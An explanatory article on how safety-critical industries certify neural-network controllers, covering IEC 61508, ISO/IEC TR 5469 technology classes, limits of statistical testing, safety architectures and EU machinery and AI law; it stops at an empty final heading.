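# How safety-critical industries certify learned controllers they cannot fully specify

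## What certifying a controller means and why learned ones resist it

A controller reads sensors and sets valves, motors or control surfaces to keep some quantity where people want it. Engineers traditionally write controllers as explicit rules or equations. To build a learned controller, they run a training procedure that uses data or trial and error to adjust the numbers inside a model, often a neural network, until the model's outputs score well on a chosen measure. Companies and researchers have tried learned controllers in chemical plants, building cooling, power grids and aircraft, where a wrong output can hurt people or wreck equipment.

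Safety-critical industries expect evidence that a machine is safe before it runs, and most of that evidence comes from comparing the machine with a written description of what it should do. No complete description exists for a learned controller, so these industries often leave the learned part uncertified, limit what it can do, and certify the equipment around it.

The ideas behind that practice come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its central standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010, before neural networks came into wide use.

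### A vessel, a controller and a trip

Suppose a chemical reaction in a steel vessel gives off gas. A controller adjusts the feed to hold the pressure near 10 bar. A second set of equipment, with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve, cuts the feed only if the pressure reaches 14 bar. Engineers call this second set a trip.

In the standard's terms, the vessel is the equipment under control. The pressurised gas is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and a burst vessel would be the hazardous event. Cutting the feed at 14 bar is a safety function, which is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one particular hazardous event. The safe state here is a vessel with its feed shut. The same definitions appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition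 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems.

Some processes are harder to bring to a safe state. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates passive measures, such as removing power, from active ones, such as injecting an inhibitor or supplying emergency cooling. An active measure has to keep working after the trip, and it fails if its power or water supply fails.

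HSE also allows a plant owner to claim no better than one dangerous failure in 10^5 hours, or about one in eleven years, for the ordinary controller. If the owner claims more, the controller itself becomes safety-related and must meet the obligations that apply to such systems. The trip must be independent enough of the controller that one fault does not disable both.

A trip can fail in two ways. A corroded spring or a worn-out sensor can cause a random failure. Engineers know roughly how often such parts fail, so they can fit two of them and test both at intervals. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, manufacture or procedure, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. If someone types 41 bar instead of 14, the trip will miss dangerous rises in pressure, and so will a second trip with the same setting.

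Systematic failures often begin in the specification. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from a book on plant accidents, describes a water main that doubled as a firefighting supply and had a low-pressure alarm. When someone closed off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The alarm worked correctly, but it monitored pressure, and its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

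HSE's *Out of control* (2003) collects cases of this kind, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports their primary causes. Of 34 incidents, 44% were due to inadequate specification, 20% to changes after commissioning, 15% to design and implementation, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 6% to installation. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but the engineers of these systems had at least tried to write down what they wanted.

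IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. It uses one scale for functions that act once a year or less, such as the trip, and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| SIL | On demand: probability of failure each time | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
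| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate of demands to find how often an on-demand function may fail when it is needed, which determines the safety integrity level (SIL) it requires. If the controller lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and the owner can accept a burst once in ten thousand years, the trip may fail once in a thousand demands. That failure rate is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

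### How certification normally works

The process starts with a hazard analysis, which yields a list of safety functions and a SIL for each. Engineers then write a specification. For the vessel, it might require the feed valve to close within three seconds if the pressure stays above 14 bar for one second. They design the hardware and software so that each requirement can be traced to identifiable parts of the design, and each part back to a requirement. Verification checks the result against the specification, line by line. Finally, an assessor who did not do the work examines the evidence. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the highest SIL in the system determines whether that assessor should be an independent person, an independent department or an independent organisation.

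For software, this chain is nearly all the evidence there is. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from the record of thousands of other relays, but a program has no wear to measure. IEC 61508 therefore recommends a list of development methods for each SIL. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) note an apparent oddity: the standard sets a numerical reliability target for a safety function but never requires anyone to demonstrate the corresponding number for its software. They knew of very few cases where a developer had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

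A safety integrity level (SIL) claim for software rests mostly on the argument that careful people followed a careful process to turn a specification into a product. This argument is indirect, but the specification gives it a definite starting point.

### Where learned behaviour breaks the chain

Suppose the plant owner replaces the vessel's controller with a neural network trained on two years of operating records. TR 5469 lists the problems engineers face in verifying such a model, and the first arises at the top of the chain.

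The training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to improve) take the place of the specification. The records only imply what the network should do at 13 bar with a cold feed, if they cover that case at all, so there is no individual statement for an engineer to trace or a tester to check. TR 5469 states that what is not in the data cannot be learned, and that what is in the data will probably be learned, though not always perfectly. Two years of records from well-run operation, for example, may contain no runaway reactions for the network to learn from.

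Learned controllers also lack separability. In conventional software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, and designers try to keep the countermeasures from interfering so that they can test each one alone. For a learned controller, a developer who worries about cold feed can add examples of it to the training set, but their effect on the network is uncertain, and they may weaken behaviour that earlier examples instilled against another hazard.

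Test coverage is less informative for a learned controller, for a related reason. Testers of ordinary software design some tests around the structure of the problem and others around the structure of the code, and the two roughly correspond. By running every branch of a program, they therefore learn something about which situations they have covered. A network has no branches that stand for "cold feed" or "blocked vent". Testers may also lack a reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, particularly with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error against a reward. If nobody knows the best feed rate for a given state, testers can't easily mark the network's choice as a failure.

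The plant also drifts as catalysts age, suppliers change and sensors go out of calibration, until it no longer matches its records. Retraining can help, but it produces a different controller that the old test results don't cover. A controller that keeps learning while it runs moves steadily away from the version its developers tested.

TR 5469 does offer some sensible but partial remedies. Developers can check that the training and test data include sufficiently varied cases of every hazard in the analysis, and that the network's outputs stay stable under small changes of input. But the report acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. It classifies AI techniques by how much assurance such measures can provide.

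Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, doubts that the report describes controllers properly. The report treats an AI system as a trained model that an algorithm consults, for instance to make a prediction, and leaves the algorithm to existing standards. But in NASA's modified F-15, which flew in the early 2000s with a neural network in its flight controls, the network helped determine the commands to the actuators, a role the report gives to conventional software. Ladkin also argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and that the statistical alternative remains controversial.

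### Why testing cannot close the gap

The statistical alternative is to treat the controller as a black box, run it many times and count the failures. This approach is attractive for learned systems because testers only need to be able to recognise a failure, not specify how the controller works internally.

A fixed program is either correct or incorrect for each input, but it still has a probability of failure because the inputs it receives from the world are random, which makes its failures random too. Butler and Finelli explain this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. The same reasoning applies to a trained network.

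If a controller fails on a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true fraction is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which means n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the following results at 95% confidence for the weaker end of each SIL band.

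| SIL | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 × 10^5 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 × 10^6 | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^7 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^8 | 34,000 |

Showing that the vessel's trip meets its target of one failure in a thousand demands takes about 3,000 successful demands in a row, which could be done on a test rig. For a continuous function with a target of 10^-7 failures per hour, the test would have to run for about 3,400 years without a failure.

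The usual performance figures for machine learning fall far short of what safety certification requires. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train maker Alstom note that models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy and that railways currently keep AI out of safety-critical functions. Accuracy is measured per input, while dangerous failures are counted per hour, and most misclassifications hurt nobody. But a model that is 99% accurate and makes one decision a second gets 36 of them wrong every hour, so something else has to make nearly all of those errors harmless.

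*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. It considers an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that the system survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After a thousand hours without failure, then, the system has an even chance of running for another thousand. An observer who wants a median time to failure of 10^9 hours has to watch for 10^9 hours without failure or start with strong grounds for confidence. In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is a median of 10^6 hours and the test lasts only 10^3, so the observer essentially has to believe beforehand that the system meets the requirement.

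Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but it still takes too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

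The more serious reply is to test faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli accept part of it. If a system takes one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrinks to about 16 months. They object that flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, that slower systems usually need longer to process each one, and that someone must still judge whether every answer was right. Cheap computing has weakened the first two objections for learned controllers, many of which train in simulators. A thousand simulated vessels, each running a hundred times faster than a real one, would complete 3 × 10^7 simulated hours in under two weeks.

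Such a run, however, measures how often the controller fails on simulated inputs. All of these calculations assume that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use. Littlewood and Strigini ask that test cases be statistically representative, and they cite industrial projects in which predictions from testing held up in service. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter, arguing that the distribution must be identical because one missing input can spoil the result. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. Operating records from ordinary use would never show it. If a new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, whatever its history. They also describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS in any way. The program stopped working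 soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Hardly any real installation could literally meet the "identical" condition, and for a target like one in a thousand the looser version seems a workable basis for a claim. At 10^-7 per hour the stricter reading is hard to avoid, because inputs too rare to appear in any record can still occur often enough to break the target. A learned controller's actions also affect which states the vessel passes through, so records from the years under the old controller come from a different distribution, even if nothing else in the plant has changed.

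Fixing faults as they appear does not make the method work either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, but the rest rarely cause failures and so take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every repair may also introduce a worse fault, so confidence has to build up again afterwards. A network is usually repaired by retraining, which can change its behaviour on any input.

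Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other kinds of evidence could supply the confidence that testing doesn't. A good development method justifies some confidence, but if it has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of succeeding again at 11/12. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, a case of common-cause failure. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think combining all of these helps, but not dramatically.

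They do not conclude that extremely reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. People learned this by watching the switches in use and could not have shown it in advance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another states that showing such reliability this way is very difficult.

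### What "certified" can mean

The phrase "certified AI controller" leaves unclear what holds the certificate. IEC 61508 contains no requirements for certificates, according to *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group called The 61508 Association. Anyone may issue one, on any evidence, for the whole standard or for a few clauses. The standard does require a compliant component to have a safety manual, which states the conditions for the component's safe use. The association considers certification "neither sufficient nor necessary" to show that a component is free enough of systematic faults.

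Certification can mean certifying a single component. The pressure sensor in the vessel's trip, for example, might carry a certificate for use up to SIL 3. That does not make the trip a SIL 3 function, because the level applies to the whole loop of sensor, logic and valve. The certificate also covers only particular hardware and software versions, so a certificate for a trained network would, or at least should, lapse each time the network is retrained.

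Certification can also refer to the system around the learned controller, where the trip has been through the full certification process but the controller has not. The scope of TR 5469 distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect equipment under an AI's control. In the second case, the assessor needs to know very little about the network, provided it cannot interfere with the trip.

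Sometimes "certified" means only that the plant's operator has looked at trial results and agreed to let the controller run. That approval may be well founded, but it does not justify claiming that the controller will have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10^5 hours, so the engineers who size the trip must assume that the trip will have to act at least that often.

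## IEC 61508 and its treatment of machine learning

IEC 61508 has seven parts, and Part 3 covers software. The 2010 edition is still in force, but IEC is close to replacing it. The explicit advice on AI in that edition is a single row in a table. TR 5469 covers AI in much more detail.

### The tables in the 2010 edition

Annex A of Part 3 lists techniques in tables, one for each stage of development, such as architecture, detailed design or testing. Each technique has a grade for each safety integrity level (SIL): highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A developer can omit a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, but has to give reasons and get the assessor to agree.

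IEC 61508 lists AI in its table on software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports the grades as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. The row covers only the use of AI to work out a response after the system has detected a fault, although the post treats it as advice on AI in general. TR 5469 gives the row's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction".

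The row does not clearly cover a network that performs the safety function itself, such as one that reads the vessel's pressure and decides whether to cut the feed. Part 7 of the standard describes a related use favorably, stating in a passage quoted by Analog Devices that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". A careful assessor would probably still take the row as a warning against any AI above SIL 1. TR 5469 does not settle the matter, since it lists the row only as under review.

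The other rows are a bigger obstacle, because they are designed for software that people write. An annex to TR 5469 assesses how far each technique in Part 3's tables applies to products that contain AI. The assessment often depends on whether the technique concerns the software that runs a network, such as mathematical libraries, or the network's learned numbers. For example, coding standards and limits on the use of pointers suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the learned numbers.

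The branch tests in Part 3 are also a poor fit for neural networks. A typical network's code multiplies and adds in much the same order whatever the pressure is, so testing a few inputs may run nearly all of the code but show little about how the network behaves.

Tracing requirements is harder still. TR 5469 illustrates the difficulty with the safety goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road, which would require a developer to define all the cases, including a person in a wheelchair. It offers a partial answer from existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which break the task down into requirements such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a given tolerance. An engineer can trace and test such a requirement with any technology, but someone still has to show that meeting it amounts to detecting a person.

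Techniques that treat the software as a black box, such as functional testing, process simulation and probabilistic testing, carry over more easily. Formal proof works for parts of an AI application but hardly for the whole. A developer who follows Part 3 conscientiously could therefore obtain excellent evidence that the computer performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but much weaker evidence that the learned weights are right.

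### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers an example of a classification scheme with two scales. The usage level describes how directly an AI component affects safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions, as in some diagnostics | No |
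| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | No |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | No |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Possible |

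The technology class describes how far known methods can assure the component. Developers can build and review a Class I component using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no known methods are enough.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
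|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus further requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

One product can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can be simple enough for Class I. If training produces a linear formula with four coefficients, engineers can check each one against what they know about the reaction and treat the formula like any other part of the design.

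The boundary between Class II and Class III is much less clear. A component belongs in Class II if methods exist that make it safe enough, which is what its developer is trying to show. In practice, the class therefore results from an assessment and can do little to guide one. The class may also depend on the safety target. A developer might find enough evidence for a network that is allowed to miss one demand in ten, but not for the same network with a limit of one in ten thousand.

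The ban on learning in service at levels A1 to C is easier to justify. A retrained network differs from the version that people tested, and reinforcement learning adds the danger of exploration. TR 5469 warns that a system that tries random actions on a dangerous process without being properly disconnected from it poses risks at least as great as those of a service robot or unmanned aircraft exploring its environment.

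### Three components in one plant

Suppose the vessel's owner replaces the trip's logic with a network that reads pressure, temperature and feed rate and shuts the valve when it predicts a runaway reaction. The network is part of the safety-related system and acts without a person, so its usage level is A1. A deep network would be Class II at best. The owner would have to freeze it before installation and find additional methods strong enough to meet the trip's target of one failure in a thousand demands. Without those methods, the network is Class III, and the scheme offers no way to use it as the trip.

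A learned optimiser that adjusts the pressure set-point to increase output takes no part in the trip, but it can affect how often the trip is needed. If it runs the vessel at 12 bar instead of 10, the pressure may reach 14 bar more often. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as its example of level C. If there is one runaway in ten years and the trip fails once in a thousand demands, the vessel will burst about once in ten thousand years. If the optimiser causes a runaway every year, the vessel will burst about once in a thousand years with the same trip.

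An optimiser that nobody knows how to assure therefore falls in the same cell of the table as a Class III network that trips the plant. The owner can avoid this by changing the plant. Conventional code could keep the set-point between 8 and 11 bar, and engineers could size the trip for the worst demand rate those limits allow. The assessor would have to decide whether this arrangement qualifies as level D, because the optimiser still influences the process even though the safety case no longer relies on it behaving well.

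TR 5469 suggests a similar change when developers cannot construct reliable correct answers to test against, as is common in reinforcement learning. They can redesign the system to separate the learned part from the risk, which in effect moves it to level C. Or they can use back-to-back testing, which compares the component's answers with those of a well-tested alternative. This comparison is much less useful if both learned from the same data, because they are likely to have the same gaps.

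The third component is an advisory tool that runs in a sandbox, where it can read copies of the sensor data but cannot send anything to the controller or the trip. Its usage level is D. It may keep learning in service, and even a Class III model is acceptable, because the assessor can apply existing standards to the sandbox's isolation and largely ignore the model.

The tool must also remain isolated from the safety function when a person acts on its advice. If it recommends bypassing the trip during start-up and the operator cannot independently judge that advice, the tool can affect the safety function and should move to level C. Human oversight may even add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who, unaware of black ice, takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

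### Building the case for a Class II component

TR 5469 organises the evidence for such a component around three stages of making an AI system: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. It calls this the three-stage realization principle. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, identify the topics that bear on each property, select methods that address those topics, and set acceptance criteria.

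For the network that predicts runaways, the hazard analysis might list cold feed, a blocked vent and a failed stirrer. At the data stage, the developers could require a minimum number of recorded or simulated cases of each, spread over the full range of feed rates. At the training stage, they would want evidence that the network has not just memorised its examples, so they could give the test data to a separate team and limit how much worse the network may do on that data than on its training data. At the processing stage, they could limit how often a detector may miss inputs unlike anything in training.

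Developers also need an overall argument that connects the criteria to an accepted level of risk, because a trip can pass each of these tests and still not be safe enough. TR 5469 mentions several principles for setting that level, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and the French GAMAB, under which a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

For controllers, the scheme's main weakness is its treatment of feedback. TR 5469 acknowledges in a note that its three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of AI systems that are closely tied to decisions or that change the situation around them. A learned controller is always in such a loop, because its output affects the readings, such as pressure, that it receives a moment later. Errors small enough to pass a test of individual predictions can build up over an hour. This supports Ladkin's complaint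 that the report describes controllers less well than it describes models that other software consults.

### Three architectures

According to TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures without losing safety is preferable to improving the AI alone. TR 5469 describes three architectural patterns, which designers can combine.

One pattern pairs the network with a back-up built without AI, which may be another controller or simply a switch that cuts the power. A monitor switches to the back-up when it detects unfamiliar inputs, outputs beyond known limits, or signs of uncertainty inside the network. Each of these signals can mislead. Separate limits on each sensor will miss a new combination of familiar readings, such as 13 bar with a cold feed, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Designers may train a second network as the monitor, but they then have to show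 that it is independent enough of the network it monitors.

In the supervision pattern, the network controls the plant and a conventional supervisor limits its commands. Tight fixed limits are easy to check, but they may constrain the network so much that it brings little benefit. Fixed limits also suit processes that respond immediately, but the vessel's contents may keep heating after the feed stops, so a feed rate that is safe at 10 bar could be dangerous at 13 bar. The limits then have to depend on the state of the plant. Control engineers can use methods such as barrier functions to calculate a set of states that the plant will not leave as long as the supervisor restricts commands near the edge of that set. These sets are typically conservative, so the supervisor sometimes blocks safe actions.

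Redundancy with voting uses several networks and takes the majority's answer. Suppose three networks each miss 1% of dangerous pressure rises, and the trip acts when at least two of them ask for it. If the misses are independent, the trip fails when two or three networks miss together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400. Now suppose that a tenth of each network's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of runaway missing from everyone's data. That cause alone defeats the vote once in a thousand demands. Adding a fourth or fifth network would not help with it.

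Designers can make shared causes less likely by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. TR 5469 also allows them to use simulation to show that the networks do not fail together. But if the simulation leaves out the same kind of runaway as the training data, it will not reveal the shared failure. Voting is therefore the least convincing of the three patterns for a high SIL. An assessor can examine a back-up or a supervisor with established methods because it is conventional equipment, whereas a vote among networks still depends on what the networks learned.

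### The third edition

IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for voting in February 2025. The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adopts the three classes as "software technology classes". It covers Class I software, but covers Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that follows on from TR 5469. It gives no route to compliance for Class III software, although a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class.

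The draft states that engineers cannot in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target failure rate. TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements for Class II software, but there are none for Class III, so a developer of Class III software has no basis for the claim.

The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. Its scope, as given on the website of BSI, the British standards body, applies the document to Class I and then names Classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb, so the sentence alone could include or exclude them. The wording of Part 1 suggests that IEC does not intend to cover Class III software.

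Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published the edition by mid-month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's summary of the final Part 1, IEC (2026), still lists a clarification of the scope on AI among the main changes, but it omits the rules for each class, so the published wording could differ from the draft.

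TS 22440 is also unfinished. Its Part 3, which contains application examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. If the third edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, developers of Class II components will have to follow a standard that relies on a partly finished specification.

### Proven in use

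A manufacturer can sometimes support a safety claim with a "proven in use" argument, which is based on a component's operating history. Lundteigen explains the hardware version in a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The standard's usual route bases the amount of redundancy partly on the share of a device's failures that are safe or detectable. The alternative relies on field data and can require less redundancy. In Lundteigen's example of a SIL 2 trip, it allows one pressure transmitter instead of two.

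In return, the manufacturer has to take its failure rates from similar devices in similar conditions and allow for the uncertainty in those rates. There is no agreed minimum amount of experience. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that. The manufacturer would also depend on its customers to record every failure properly.

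If a learned component ran for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, the rule that n is about 3/p would support a dangerous failure rate below 10^-7 per hour with 95% confidence, as long as future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. But Lundteigen notes that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate field data, and retraining a network is a large upgrade. After retraining, the developer has to start counting hours from zero again, unless they can show that the old experience still applies.

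Many learned controllers also have no identical copies whose operating hours can be pooled. A thousand transmitters of the same model accumulate a thousand hours of evidence every hour, but a thousand networks trained on the records of different plants are closer to a thousand different products that each gain one hour. The argument is more likely to succeed for a product like a person-detecting camera, if the manufacturer ships the same frozen network in every unit and customers use the cameras in similar places.

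TR 5469 describes extending proven-in-use reasoning to AI as relatively novel. According to IEC's summary of changes, the third edition of IEC 61508-7 revises the annex on proven-in-use claims with new wording, explanations and examples.

### What a certificate covers

TR 5469 mentions a certificate for TensorRT, software from the chip maker Nvidia that converts a trained model into a form that runs efficiently. A certified converter can help a developer show that the installed program computes what the trained model computes, but it provides no evidence that the model recognises a runaway reaction. TR 5469 contrasts TensorRT with off-the-shelf training software such as TensorFlow, whose users find it difficult to meet the standard's requirement for certified tools.

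The draft third edition leaves room for similar confusion. A manufacturer that runs a Class III network on a processor meeting the hardware requirements for SIL 3 could accurately advertise "SIL 3 AI hardware". A buyer therefore needs to find out whether a certificate covers the chip, the software that runs the network, a conventional monitor around the network, or one frozen version of the network. In the last case, the certificate is useful only with a statement of the inputs and operating conditions that the assessor considered.

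### The case for caution and its cost

Conventional trips work well for many hazards, and engineers know how they fail. An owner who replaces a pressure switch with a network gives up that knowledge for a benefit that may be small. Analog Devices' post cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare's distinction between designs so simple that they obviously have no deficiencies and designs so complicated that they have no obvious ones. A large network is firmly in the second group, and a mistake in a trip can kill people.

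The objection to this approach is that it also excludes useful protection. Some hazards have no simple signature. A pressure switch cannot detect a person in a robot's path, or the early signs of a runaway an hour before the pressure rises. Suppose a network detects nine runaways in ten early enough for the ordinary controller to stop them, and the owner leaves the existing trip in place. The trip then must act once in a hundred years instead of once in ten. If it is still as reliable on the remaining runaways, the vessel will burst about once in 100,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

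TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. If the network is Class III, however, the table lists no adequate method even for this use. The owner could install it without claiming credit for it and keep the trip sized for one runaway in ten years. That seems reasonable if the network can only cut the feed. But every false alarm causes an unnecessary shutdown and a restart, which has hazards of its own, and operators may switch off a device that stops the plant too often.

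Cautious tables may also discourage developers from using AI where the tables were not meant to apply. *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to a railway software standard, would remind developers that the standard's table of architecture techniques is mainly for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also add examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical, and it encourages developers to explore AI where they can do so safely. This clarification suggests that some developers have been applying the table too broadly.

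According to Analog Devices' post, the benefits of AI may eventually force a change in the advice. The present caution seems right for a network that is the only protection against a hazard, because nobody has a good way to show that it will work when needed. That caution seems excessive for a network that can only add an extra stop. The owner of such a network mainly has to show that it cannot block or delay the trip, and that its false alarms do not create more danger than the network removes. Engineers can show the first with the methods they already use for separating equipment, and they can measure the false alarms in a trial.

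## European law on learned safety components

A company can decline to follow IEC 61508 unless a contract or regulator requires it, but it has less choice under two European laws. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or first use in the EU, and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in most industries and imposes its strictest requirements on those it classifies as high-risk. Neither law sets a target failure rate like those in the SIL tables.

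### Who assesses the component

Part A of Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories of products for which the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only that system.

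Part B includes conventional devices for detecting people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves if, for all the relevant requirements, they follow harmonised standards (European standards that count as evidence of compliance). Two cameras that do the same job can therefore require different assessment procedures, depending on whether a person wrote the detection rules or a neural network learned them.

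The regulation reserves Part A for products that carry a serious inherent risk and meet a further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Both conditions apply to learned components. The European Commission can move a category out of Part A as methods improve.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) sets out the two ways the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. The first applies to safety components of products under listed EU product laws, if the product needs third-party assessment. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, unless the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating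 and electricity.

For these infrastructure uses, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name) does the assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which the Act can require an outside assessor. A provider that claims the exemption for low-risk systems must still document its reasons and register the system.

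### A camera in a robot cell and a network in a substation

The Machinery Regulation excludes high-voltage switchgear and transformers, so a neural network that protects them comes under the AI Act alone. For example, one company might sell a network that reads the temperature and dissolved gases in a substation transformer and opens the circuit breaker when it predicts a fire. Another might sell a camera with a network that stops an industrial robot when a person comes too close. Someone could die if either device failed to act, but the exclusion applies only to the first.

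| | Camera that stops a robot | Network that disconnects a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Annex III, point 2 |
| Assessor | Notified body | The provider |
| Result | Under type examination, a certificate for up to five years | The provider's own declaration |
| Records | Software versions for five years, safety decisions for one | Event logs, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents |
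| Start date | 20 January 2027, with AI duties to follow by 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The camera's manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In type examination, the notified body studies the technical documents, examines a specimen and tests it where necessary. In the other two, the body either assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system or examines each unit. The technical documents must include the risk assessment. For a machine that relies on sensors for safety, they must also describe, where appropriate, the data, development, testing and validation behind it.

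The Machinery Regulation also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, and that a self-evolving machine not act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

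The transformer network's provider has to manage risks throughout the network's life, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, and provide for human oversight. The network must be appropriately accurate and robust, and the provider must run a quality management system. These duties cover more of the development process than the machinery rules do, but no one outside the company has to confirm that the provider has met them before the network goes into service.

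Neither law contains an equivalent of Class III, the TR 5469 class for technology with no known adequate methods of assurance. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting some objectives, the design must approach them as far as possible. A notified body must still refuse a certificate if the product fails the applicable requirements. For a deep network, that judgement will depend heavily on the body's expertise until suitable standards exist.

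### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

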